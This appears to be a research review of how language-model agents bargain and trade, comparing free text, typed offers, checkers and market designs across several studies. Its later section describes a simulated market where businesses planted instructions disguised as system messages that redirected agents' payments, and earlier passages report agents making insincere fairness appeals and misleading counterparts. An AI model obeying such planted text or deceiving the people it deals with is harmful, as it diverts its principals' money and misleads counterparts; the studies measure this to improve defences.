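Removing text did not bring the models closer to 1.25 rounds in the supply negotiations, so chatting probably did not cause the delay. The opening offers suggest other causes. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the best quantities for high and low demand, which was right for neither kind of buyer. Buyers who went first revealed their demand by ordering 77.8 units on average when it was high and 41.6 when it was low. But the two sides then haggled over the payment, and these negotiations also took about three rounds.

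Stronger models did not finish in fewer rounds. Qwen3-Max realised 98.7% of the possible surplus but took 3.75 rounds, which left 50.8% after discounting. The older Gemini-2.5-Flash took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3%. These losses depend entirely on how much value is lost in each round. Language models can exchange offers in seconds, so a company may lose almost nothing from two extra rounds unless a person has to approve each offer. Liang and Xu treat discounting as a stress test.

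The models settled sooner when delay reduced their payoffs. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts and the payoffs, negotiations took 4.02 rounds, compared with 3.39 when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9. Efficiency stayed at about 95%. GPT-5.2 also finished sooner with more reasoning, taking 2.95 rounds at the lowest reasoning setting and 2.53 at the highest, again without a significant change in efficiency before discounting.

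### Who gains when the talking stops

On average, buyers in the supply negotiations got 53.5% of the surplus with text and 54.8% without it. The small change in the average conceals shifts in both directions:

| Model | Buyer's share: text | Buyer's share: offers only | Detectable shift without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | Towards buyers |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | Towards buyers |
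| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | None |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | None |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | Towards sellers |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | Towards sellers |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | None |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | None |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | None |

The shift for Gemini-3-Pro is the least certain, with a p-value of 0.033, and would not be significant after correcting for testing nine models. Text may still have had an effect on the models marked "none". The buyer's share fell further for Qwen3-32B than for Gemini-3-Flash, but Qwen3-32B's results varied too much to rule out chance.

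GPT-4o-mini's large shift may come from its buyers accepting fewer losing deals without text, rather than from better bargaining. With text, they accepted a loss in about a third of their deals, and Liang and Xu appear to include such deals when they average the buyer's share, so fewer of these mistakes would raise the average.

In the house sale, the channel hardly affected the price. Here are the results from Shah and colleagues:

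| Who bargained | Median price: language | Median price: numbers only | Seller's anchor: language | Seller's anchor: numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | $229,500 | $230,200 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | $227,500 | $227,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | $226,500 | $226,800 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,000 | $228,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,000 | $227,000 |

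The buyers' anchor was $225,000 for every model in both versions. Shah and colleagues describe the anchor both as the first offer and as the centre of a curve fitted to all of a side's offers. The human data fit only the second description. With language, human buyers had an anchor of $230,500, $1,000 above the sellers'. If these had been first offers, the two sides would have had a deal immediately.

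Shah and colleagues also used the curves to measure how suddenly each side conceded, on a scale from 0 (steady concessions) to 1 (a short burst). GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored 0.01 with language and 0.04 without, compared with 0.64 and 0.60 for human buyers. No model's score changed by more than 0.06. However, these scores are rough, because a negotiation lasted only five or six turns and each curve has four adjustable parameters.

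### Patience and the choice of model

In Liang and Xu's results, the supply negotiators also had strong tendencies that text alone does not explain. With text, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus across OpenAI's three models, 50% across Google's three and 70% across Alibaba's three Qwen models. Without text, Qwen buyers still got by far the most, at 67%, but OpenAI's average rose to 52%, mostly because of GPT-4o-mini, while Google's fell to 46%.

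The clearest case is Qwen3-Max. When it bargained against itself, the buyer took 91% of the surplus with or without messages, which could mean that it bargains hard as a buyer or concedes easily as a seller. Liang and Xu also paired it with GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, using text. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller in these pairings, while Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller against the other two models. This suggests that Qwen3-Max's concessions as a seller explain much of the 91% result.

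When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did better as buyer and as seller. GPT-5-mini buyers got 35% from GPT-5.2 sellers, while GPT-5.2 buyers got 52% from GPT-5-mini sellers. But a strong model can lose out to one from another company, so an owner should test an agent against the models it is likely to meet.

Buyers got a larger share when they were more patient than sellers, as theory predicts, but the effect was weaker than predicted. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer's benchmark share was 13%, but language-model buyers got 40%. When the discount factors were reversed, the benchmark share was 91%, but the buyers got 71%. Patience was the most important of the conditions that Liang and Xu varied, but together those conditions explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares.

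An owner can also give an agent a discount factor that differs from the owner's real one. With a real factor of 0.9, GPT-5-mini buyers earned $234 more per negotiation when their prompt contained 0.7 instead. Sellers of every model did best on average with the real factor. Liang and Xu chose the best settings after seeing the results, so a new set of negotiations might show smaller gains.

### Text as persuasion

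Messages might matter because they persuade the other side to concede, and agents in the supply negotiations did try to persuade. Liang and Xu had another language model compare the agents' public messages with their private reasoning. In 56.5% of turns, it found an agent appealing to fairness while reasoning only about its own profit. People did not validate these labels, and an appeal to fairness can be sincere in one sense even if the agent also wants more money.

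If the messages were persuasive, the side that used them better should do worse without them. The results for the OpenAI sellers and the Gemini buyers are consistent with this, but neither sellers nor buyers benefited consistently across models.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tests persuasion when one side knows the other's limit. A buyer and a seller bargain over a cheap product, such as a bag of rice, for up to six rounds. In each round, both name a price and send a message at the same time. The protocol repeats Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed bids until the prices meet, so there is no accept message.

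With all five models in the main experiment, the uninformed side got the better price, although one would expect the informed side to do so. The uninformed side usually opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit, which it could not see, and still did better despite then making larger concessions. The informed side opened less aggressively and conceded more than when both sides knew everything.

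The informed agents were not especially honest. A language-model judge scored them at about 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale where 0 means lying and 2 means withholding information without lying. But their misleading messages did not get them better prices.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then hid the messages between GPT-5.2 agents. An uninformed buyer's advantage fell from 0.178 to 0.095 of the surplus, while an uninformed seller's barely changed, from 0.073 to 0.056. The text therefore mattered when the buyer was uninformed, and the prices produced the rest of the effect.

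Training can make an agent depend more on messages. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit. When the seller did not know the buyer's limit, a trained buyer shifted the price by 0.217 of the surplus with messages and by 0.012 without them. A trained seller kept its price advantage without messages but closed 2.5% of its deals, compared with 63% when messages were available. These agents had trained with messages, so hiding them may have confused the agents as well as prevented persuasion.

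An agent can also influence the other side through its pattern of offers. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five leading models. The most successful model opened far above its cost, then conceded enough to reach a deal. It had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. Models that conceded quickly did poorly as buyers. The researchers did not run the negotiations without messages, so this result does not separate the effect of the offers from that of the text.

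### Text as a place to reason

Language models often solve problems better when they can write out intermediate steps. If the messages served this purpose, a protocol without free text might make an agent less capable as well as limit what it can communicate.

This is unlikely to explain much in the supply negotiations. Seven of the nine models can reason before they reply, and a ban on messages does not prevent that. The other two, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, had a field for private reasoning, but the prompt's reply format put it last, after the numbers and the message. A model that follows this order chooses its offer before it writes any explanation.

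The explanation could still help in later rounds if the model rereads it. But when the message field was removed for the two models without built-in reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's efficiency fell by almost ten points, while Qwen2.5-14B's rose by a statistically insignificant 1.6 points. A better test would allow no messages and compare agents that reason before choosing an offer with agents that don't.

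Designers can easily get the order of the fields wrong. An agent's private reasoning can inform its typed proposal only if the agent writes the reasoning first.

### Text as a source of arithmetic error

Text might also make a bad deal sound reasonable. In the supply negotiations with text, at least one side accepted an expected loss in 138 of 2,136 deals (6.5%), although Liang and Xu had instructed the agents never to do so. The flagship models made no such deals. GPT-4o-mini made them 36.2% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B 20.0%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only baseline model with built-in reasoning, 2.9%.

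Buyers made most of the mistakes. To check a contract, a seller only has to multiply the quantity by its unit cost of $30, but a buyer has to estimate sales when demand is uncertain. In one negotiation, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit. The expected revenue was about $2,161, so the buyer would lose about $239 on average. Some sellers also got their easier calculation wrong. One offered 45 units for $900 and claimed to be covering its costs, which were $1,350.

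These agents wrote confidently about wrong numbers, but this does not show that the writing caused the errors. The appendix tables that compare the two versions report agreement, efficiency, rounds and buyers' shares, but not the rate of loss-making deals. Readers cannot infer that rate from efficiency, because an overpayment moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing the total.

Numeric fields do not prevent such errors either. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini entered the unit price where the total payment belonged, and software would have accepted those numbers as a valid proposal.

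### What the prompts may have decided

A prompt can fix so much of an agent's behaviour that free text has little left to change. Shah and colleagues print the buyer's prompts for a related experiment on bargaining power, which set a target price of $225,000, also the seller's secret minimum. If the buyers in the main comparison had the same target, they stuck to $225,000 because they were instructed to, not because they failed to work out a better strategy. The unchanged price would then be weak evidence that language doesn't matter.

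Other information in the prompt affected the agreed prices in that related experiment. When the prompt described the house and the sale prices of neighbouring houses, GPT-4.1-mini agreed on median prices of $230,000 to $233,800 across six scenarios. Without this description, the median was $225,000 in all six. In the main comparison, the same model agreed on $225,000 even though both sides had information about the house, so the rest of the prompt's wording must matter too.

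Liang and Xu told their agents that the proposer gets a larger share than the responder, which could have encouraged proposers to ask for more. Going first still made little difference. Buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did.

Removing text can also change other parts of an experiment. The version without talk in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) also leaves out a prompt that asks agents to reflect after the game. Agents that normally receive news about their projects at the start of the conversation get it just before they decide. The news is the same, but the model may respond to its new position in the prompt.

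Self-play adds another difficulty, because removing text changes both sides at once. If prices rise, the seller may have become tougher or the buyer weaker. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using a simulated opponent whose offers don't depend on whether its messages sound friendly or threatening. Any effect of the wording must then come from how the tested model reacts to it.

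## Language models given schemas, checkers and required steps

The supply negotiations had no chat-only version, but Albayaydh and Zhao directly compared chat against typed offers. They also tried a checker, a program that examines every message before delivering it.

### A schema and a checker

Albayaydh and Zhao's schema allows three types of message. An offer states how much of each issue the sender wants, along with a turn number and a deadline. An acceptance must refer to a particular offer. A "reject and exit" message gives a reason and ends the talks. These are the moves of alternating offers, and the schema has no type for free text. They designed it to run over A2A, though their sample code simply passes messages between two models.

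If a message breaks a rule, the checker returns it to the sender with an error, and the other agent never sees it. If a message is legal but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one, the checker delivers it and records a warning.

Some of the rules could cause problems. Under one of them, the shares that the two agents claim in their latest offers may not add up to more than the whole of any issue. Taken literally, this bans disagreement, because if one agent asks for 70 of 100 units, the other may ask for at most 30, which it could already get by accepting. Another rule stops an agent from making offers that are worse for itself two turns in a row unless it gives a reason, but talks under the monotonic concession protocol move forward through such steps. The sample code omits the checker, so it does not show how strictly the tests applied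 either rule.

### Agreement without much trading

In the main task, two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent values a unit of A at 2 points and a unit of B at 1, and the second agent has the opposite values. They get 400 points in total if each takes all the units of the type it prefers, and 300, an efficiency of 75%, if they split both types evenly.

When the first agent gets *a* units of A and *b* units of B, the total is

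300 + *a* − *b*

The total therefore exceeds 300 only if the agents trade one issue for the other. Giving everything to one agent also scores 300, so a result near 75% shows that the agents traded little, but doesn't show whether they shared equally.

Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout, bargained against copies of themselves 30 times under each set of rules. In the chat version, the prompt asked for a division both sides found acceptable and limited only the number of messages.

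| Model | Rules | Agreement | Efficiency, failures as zero | Efficiency of deals | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 90.0% | 67.8% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema | 100% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Chat | 93.3% | 71.1% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Schema | 100% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
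| Llama 4 Scout | Schema and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The smaller model always reached a deal with the schema, but its deals were hardly better than an even split. By the formula, an efficiency of 75.8% means each agent got about 52 units of the issue it prefers, and 78.2% means about 56. The schema helped this model reach agreement more than it helped it find good trades. Llama 4 Scout learned something from the structure, or at least behaved differently under it, since its agents went from about 52 units to about 67. These conversions are approximate because the agents' values varied somewhat between negotiations.

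Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that models trained to be agreeable may settle for a split that sounds fair, but they did not test this. The agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also used typed messages and came much closer to full efficiency on a different task, so typed messages do not limit every model to about 75% efficiency.

The checker had no clear effect on average efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao consider the smaller spread their most robust result because it appeared with both models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fall from 15.2 to 8.3 is unlikely to be chance. But the schema without a checker had raised the spread from 10.2 to 15.2, so the checker mostly removed variation that the schema had introduced. For Llama 4 Scout, the fall from 6.6 to 5.8 could easily be chance with 30 negotiations in each group.

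This comparison also changes several rules at once. The schema requires complete proposals, limits the possible replies and leaves out free text, and any of these could have affected the results.

### Agreements that the software missed

The agreement rates depend on how software reads the chat. Albayaydh and Zhao's software searched for the word "ACCEPT" on a line of its own and for a division worded in a particular way. With typed messages, software only has to find an acceptance.

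In an early run, it counted agreements in only 70% of the smaller model's chats. After the researchers corrected the software, a new run gave 90%. They then read the three remaining failures:

- In one, the agents agreed on 60 units of A and 40 of B but never wrote "ACCEPT".
- In another, an agent wrote "ACCEPT" on the same line as the division.
- In the third, an agent made a counterproposal and accepted it in the same message.

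The first two were real agreements, so the rate rises to 29 of 30, or about 97%. The third involved real confusion that a typed protocol would have prevented.

If the two missed deals were of average quality, counting them would raise the chat's efficiency, with failures scored as zero, from 67.8% to about 73%. The schema without a checker would then lead by three points instead of eight. The researchers don't report reading the two chats in which Llama 4 Scout failed to agree. They also describe reading only failures, so the software may have counted some agreements that never happened.

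Free text can therefore look worse than typed messages just because it is harder to score. Bergemann and colleagues call this the measurement problem. A price in a chat may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. A fairer test would let two agents chat freely, have each enter the agreed terms in a form, and count the talks as successful if the forms matched.

### An auction and a three-way division

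The same kind of mistake affected Albayaydh and Zhao's second task, an auction. Llama 4 Scout often wrote numbered reasoning before its bid, and the software took the first number in the reply as the bid. The researchers fixed this and reran the auction.

Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90 and bid for it in a second-price auction, which is strategy-proof. With both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B, the agent with the highest value won all 30 auctions. Scout's winner bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B's winner bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged about 89.

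Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's guarantee held for one model and hardly at all for the other. But strategy-proofness means only that agents lose nothing by bidding honestly, not that they will do so. If the rivals bid no more than their own values, any bid above 65 wins the item at the same price, so the smaller model lost nothing by bidding inaccurately, though it could in a closer auction.

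Measuring only efficiency would have hidden this difference between the models, as Albayaydh and Zhao point out. An owner who replaces the model behind an agent should therefore check the agent's bids as well as its results. Losing bids also matter because they set the price, but the published results cover only winning bids.

In the third task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, each knowing only its own costs. They succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts, with an efficiency of 52.2%, before the researchers reached their daily limit on model calls. These results cannot show whether structure helps, because a programming error gave agents the same strict message format under every set of rules.

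There are 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign the jobs, and all three agents had to agree on one within six rounds. Each saw only the current proposal and its own costs. As with the reviewers in DialOp, a rejected proposal would have revealed little about what the others needed. The small model may also have been too weak for the task, and the researchers kept no transcripts that could help distinguish between the two explanations.

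### Requiring a trade before each offer

Typed messages alone did not make the smaller model trade, so a designer might instruct agents to trade. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested such an instruction in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. A buyer and a seller, both copies of Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, warranty and the value of the buyer's old car. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. Each turn contained a few sentences and a typed counteroffer or acceptance.

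In the first test, agents learned the other side's priorities. When only the seller had this information, the seller's average result fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for the ideal deal. The agents' private reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but sellers tended to grant what the buyer wanted without getting anything important in return. The final price also followed the first price in the conversation much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

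The researchers then required both agents to complete a trade plan before every offer:

1. Name a term to concede and explain why conceding it is cheap.
2. Name a term to demand in return and explain why.
3. Combine them in a sentence of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

The experiment included 100 negotiations for each combination of plan and information. The last column below shows the two sides' combined result multiplied by the share of negotiations that succeeded.

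| Agents know each other's priorities | Trade plan | Distance from an efficient deal | No deal | Combined result, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.084 | 5% | 1.05 |
| No | Yes | 0.095 | 5% | 1.03 |
| Yes | No | 0.053 | 13% | 1.01 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.058 | 20% | 0.93 |

The plans made individual turns look more strategic, but the deals did not improve. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose by seven percentage points. That rise may be due to chance, because two of the study's runs under the same conditions, without plans or information, had failure rates of 5% and 13%. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the plan raised informed agents' failure rate only from 11% to 13%, and efficiency again did not clearly improve.

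In one exchange, both sides proposed sensible trades, but the seller's undid the buyer's. The buyer offered a 15% down payment if the seller would pay $7,000 for the old car. The seller offered to include accessories but wanted to pay only $5,000 for the old car.

The protocol may have contributed to this failure. An agent making a counteroffer lists only the terms it wants to change, and the software copies the rest from the previous offer. The seller could therefore keep the buyer's 15% down payment while cancelling the payment meant to compensate for it. If the receiver had to accept or reject the two changes together, rejecting the demand would also cancel the concession. Cosentino and colleagues did not test such a rule, and they attribute the failure mainly to the agents' inability to plan over several turns.

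### Choosing an offer and putting it into words

With a trade plan, the language model still chooses the offer. A designer can instead have a separate program choose it and have the language model write only the message.

This separation is older than today's language models. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, collected 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over items from the classified-ads site Craigslist. People chatted freely, but a sale required one side to enter a formal offer and the other to accept it. The researchers used these conversations to build an agent with three parts:

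1. A parser reduces each message to a short code, so that "How about 150?" becomes propose(150).
2. A manager looks at the codes so far and chooses the next one, such as counter(245).
3. A generator finds a sentence that somebody used in a similar situation and inserts the new price.

The parser used simple rules, such as treating the first price in a conversation as a proposal. It could make the same kinds of mistakes as Albayaydh and Zhao's software, but because there was a formal offer at the end, those mistakes didn't determine whether a sale had happened.

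He and colleagues compared this design with a network that produced its replies word by word. People bargained with each agent and rated how human it seemed. A deal at an agent's target price has a utility of 1, and a deal halfway between the listing price and the buyer's target has a utility of 0. The last column counts each failure as −1, as in training.

| Agent | Human-likeness (1 to 5) | Agreement | Utility of deals | Utility including failures |
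|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Words, imitating people | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Codes, imitating people | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Codes, with prices set by a rule | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Words, trained for utility | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Codes, trained for utility | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |

Reinforcement learning made the word-based agent repetitive, with three sentences making up 82% of its messages. The code-based agent avoided this because training changed only the manager. Both agents learned to insist on their target price because the simulated partner in training gave in after a few turns, but real people got annoyed and left. The agent that followed a simple price rule, splitting the difference whenever it made a counteroffer, did better than the two trained against this unrealistic partner.

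*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language models. Models acting as buyers bargained over 930 Amazon products with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, as the seller. On their own, most of the models opened at more than 80% of their budget and on average lost money. One buyer with a budget of $32 first offered $30.

The researchers' remedy, OG-Narrator, takes the price away from the language model. With a budget of *B* and a limit of *T* turns, a formula sets the buyer's price in turn *t*:

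*p* = (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*/*T*) × *B*

With a budget of $100 and ten turns, the buyer starts at $50 and raises the offer by $5 per turn. The program accepts if the seller asks for no more than the buyer's current offer. The language model only writes the accompanying message.

Xia and colleagues report that the program raised the deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88%. For Yi-34B, the deal rate in cases where a worthwhile deal existed rose from 34% to 90%. Part of the improvement came from correct formatting, because the program also wrote the typed action. Phi-2, a small model not trained for chat, completed 47 valid sessions on its own and 890 with the program.

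ChatGPT was also a weak seller. With OG-Narrator, every buyer's share of the profit exceeded 100%, so ChatGPT was on balance selling below cost. A better seller could exploit the formula by waiting for the last turn, when the buyer offers the whole budget. The formula also uses only the price from the seller's messages. In the house sale, it would keep raising the buyer's offer even if the seller only wanted to stay until August.

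*AgreeMate* (2024) partly undid the separation by having one language model both choose the code and write the message, without a separate parser. Zhang and colleagues keep the two steps fully separate for the simulated opponent in their test. A program sets the opponent's action and price, and a language model then puts them into words under instructions not to change either.

### Training models to make binding offers

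Bergemann and colleagues separate offers from messages but have one model produce both. An agent can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices or quit. Only offers and the responses to them can create a deal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a similar set of actions. When a buyer accepts, it must repeat the seller's last offer exactly, so it cannot add conditions to its acceptance.

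These rules make results easy to score but do not stop agents from accepting bad deals. In a third of the scenarios in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, no price suited both sides. In those scenarios, GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a loss 11.5% of the time when the buyer was OpenAI's o3, even though they were prompted to calculate their gain before every decision.

The researchers also trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then bargained with GPT-4.1 and learned by reinforcement from eight attempts at each scenario. These are some of the results against GPT-4.1:

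| Model and measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller: deals, where worthwhile | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller: share of surplus in deals | 39.4% | Between 51% and 68% | 40.2% |
| 8B buyer: share of surplus in deals | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B seller: deals, where none was worthwhile | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

The models learned to hold out for better terms through imitation, then went back to closing deals after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gave an agent its share of the surplus plus points for correct formatting and consistent offers. An agent earned nothing for either walking away or accepting a loss, so the reward gave it no reason to prefer walking away from a bad deal.

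Whether holding out was worthwhile depended on the role. Multiplying the deal rate by the share gives the 14B seller 38% of the available surplus before training, at most 34% after imitation and 40% after reinforcement learning, so closing more deals was the better policy for this seller. The 8B buyer got 12% before training and 28% after imitation, which raised its deal rate to 69.8%. After reinforcement learning, it would have got at most 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. The reward for surplus should have favoured the policy it had after imitation, so the treatment of bad deals cannot fully explain the decline.

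Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising deals below an agent's limit and training against more varied opponents. In the later *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), training improved both the number and the quality of deals. A Qwen3 seller with 30 billion parameters raised its deal rate from 35.5% to 82.8% and its share of the surplus from 5% to 70%, while its rate of sales below cost fell from 14.8% to zero. The seller could choose among several buyers, and the share of its deals made with the best one rose from 57% to 99.5%. Some of its gain therefore came from finding the right partner, which a seller cannot learn by training against a single opponent.

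## Markets run by language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far had one partner. In a market, an agent also has to find partners, and it can ignore an offer because a better one may arrive. The protocol therefore affects which offers compete as well as how agents reach each deal.

Microsoft and Anthropic have each built a market run by language-model agents. Microsoft's is a simulation that uses typed proposals. Anthropic's had no preset negotiation protocol, and people handed over real goods at the end. The two markets differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their results to isolate the effect of the protocol.

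### Typed proposals in a simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulate a market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and the larger version has 300 of them and 100 customers. The agents have five actions:

1. An assistant searches, and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions.
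2. Either side sends free text, for example to ask about parking.
3. A business sends an order proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The assistant pays, naming the proposal it accepts.
5. Either side fetches the messages that have arrived for it.

Only businesses can propose, whereas on eBay both buyers and sellers can make typed offers. An assistant that wants a lower price has to ask for it in free text. There is no reject message, so an assistant turns down a proposal by not paying for it.

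Each customer wants certain items and certain amenities, and a purchase that lacks any of them is worth nothing. The customer's utility is

value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Paying $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a utility of 22 − 10 = 12. Paying $10 at one without music gives −10.

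Bansal and colleagues define consumer welfare as the sum of these utilities. Unlike efficiency, it leaves out what the businesses earn, so it falls when a customer overpays.

With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than a program that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but had no information about amenities. When the assistants were given the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible result. Smaller models were less consistent. Qwen3-14B sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much. A rule allowing only one accepted proposal per request would prevent this overbuying.

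Longer lists of search results made things worse. These approximate figures come from the summary on Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* page, where the best possible welfare is about 2,200:

| Model | Welfare with 3 search results | Welfare with 100 search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
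| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Microsoft's text gives its figure for the longer list as 1,400, but Microsoft's chart and the 44% drop reported in the paper both suggest about 1,100.

Extra results need not do any harm, because an assistant could ignore them. Most models contacted only a few businesses. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted nearly all of them and still did worse than with three results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the model's context and make an early poor proposal more likely, which is a problem because the assistants tended to accept the first proposal they received.

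### Why the first proposal usually wins

The researchers recorded whether assistants bought from the first, second or third business to send a proposal. Microsoft's summary gives these shares:

| Model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

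All of these figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so each model probably made only about 15 purchases. Even so, results this lopsided are very unlikely to be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues conclude that response speed has a 10 to 30 times advantage over quality, but the smallest gap they mention is 4.5 times, for GPT-4.1 choosing between contractors. None of these models is among today's strongest, so newer ones may behave differently.

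This test does not fully support the comparison between speed and quality. The three businesses were identical in a related test of search order, and the test of proposals seems to have used the same design. If so, an assistant loses nothing by taking the first offer, and the test shows only that speed decides between equal offers. The falling welfare in the larger markets suggests that assistants also accept early offers that are worse, but other mistakes could have contributed to that.

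If offers do differ, accepting the first one is expensive. Suppose three restaurants quote prices that are equally likely to be anywhere from $10 to $16. The first quote averages $13 and the lowest of the three averages $11.50, so an assistant that takes the first quote overpays by an average of $1.50. A restaurant facing such assistants would also gain more from a faster reply than from a lower price. *Agentic markets* describes a related danger, in which sellers crowd a market with low-quality products to profit from agents that accept anything good enough.

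Microsoft's protocol may lead the assistant to accept the first proposal it receives. The assistant can finish its task with one payment as soon as a proposal arrives. It doesn't have to wait, and it doesn't know whether anybody else will reply. In FIPA's contract net, the initiator chooses only after a deadline, so an early bid has no advantage.

Most current standards for agents do not address who gets a resource that several agents want. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists what several of them do cover, such as whether an agent can reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity. It finds no standard yet for allocating contested resources, and points to older mechanisms such as batch auctions. A batch auction collects orders for a set time and settles them together, so nobody gains by being a second faster.

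However, Bansal and colleagues' experiments cannot show that the protocol causes the bias, because they varied the model, the search, the number and order of results, and the businesses' descriptions, but always used the same five actions. The researchers suspect a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time. The agent that bought a pen in an earlier example could also have accepted the first quote it received. It took the cheaper one instead, though that was a single run.

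A direct test would be to run the same market twice and, in one version, block payments until three proposals had arrived or a minute had passed. If the assistants then chose the best offer, a waiting rule would be enough. If they still chose the first offer, the designer would have to change the agents or let a program compare the offers.

### Misleading text around a valid proposal

Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses misleading descriptions containing invented awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or instructions to the customer's agent disguised as system messages.

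Disguised instructions could redirect every payment to a dishonest business when the agents used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b or Qwen3-4B. The two open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, also paid more to businesses with invented awards and reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

Typed proposals offered little protection because the manipulation happened before any proposal was made. The proposals also listed only dishes and prices, not amenities, so a customer who needed parking had to rely on free text to find out about it. Adding amenities to the proposal would at least put a false promise on record, but someone would still have to check it.

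### Accepting a trade without delivering

In Microsoft's market, the assistant pays when it accepts. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a market in which an agent can take the other side's goods and deliver nothing in return.

The market has 18 agents, all played by DeepSeek-V3. Each can make one of three goods but needs only the other two. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for each unit it gets of a good it needs. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one of each good it needs therefore gains 6 − 2 = 4 points. Agents can always send free text and make typed trade proposals. The receiver can accept, reject or "defect", which means keeping both sides' goods.

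Ng and Shen left these messages unchanged and added one mechanism at a time, such as public reputation scores or fines. In one version, agents could sign contracts with a penalty of 6 points for failing to deliver. In a swap of single units, a cheater would end up at least 3 points worse off than if it had delivered, because the unit it keeps is worth at most 3 points. In another version, agents could hand a trade to a neutral mediator run by the software. The agents voted in advance on what the mediator should do, for example carry out the proposed terms or cancel the trade.

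Mediation did best of the eight versions over 200 rounds, as the researchers added more and more disruptive agents. They then wrote six versions of a prompt for agents meant to wreck the mediated market. The most effective version reduced the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but trade continued.

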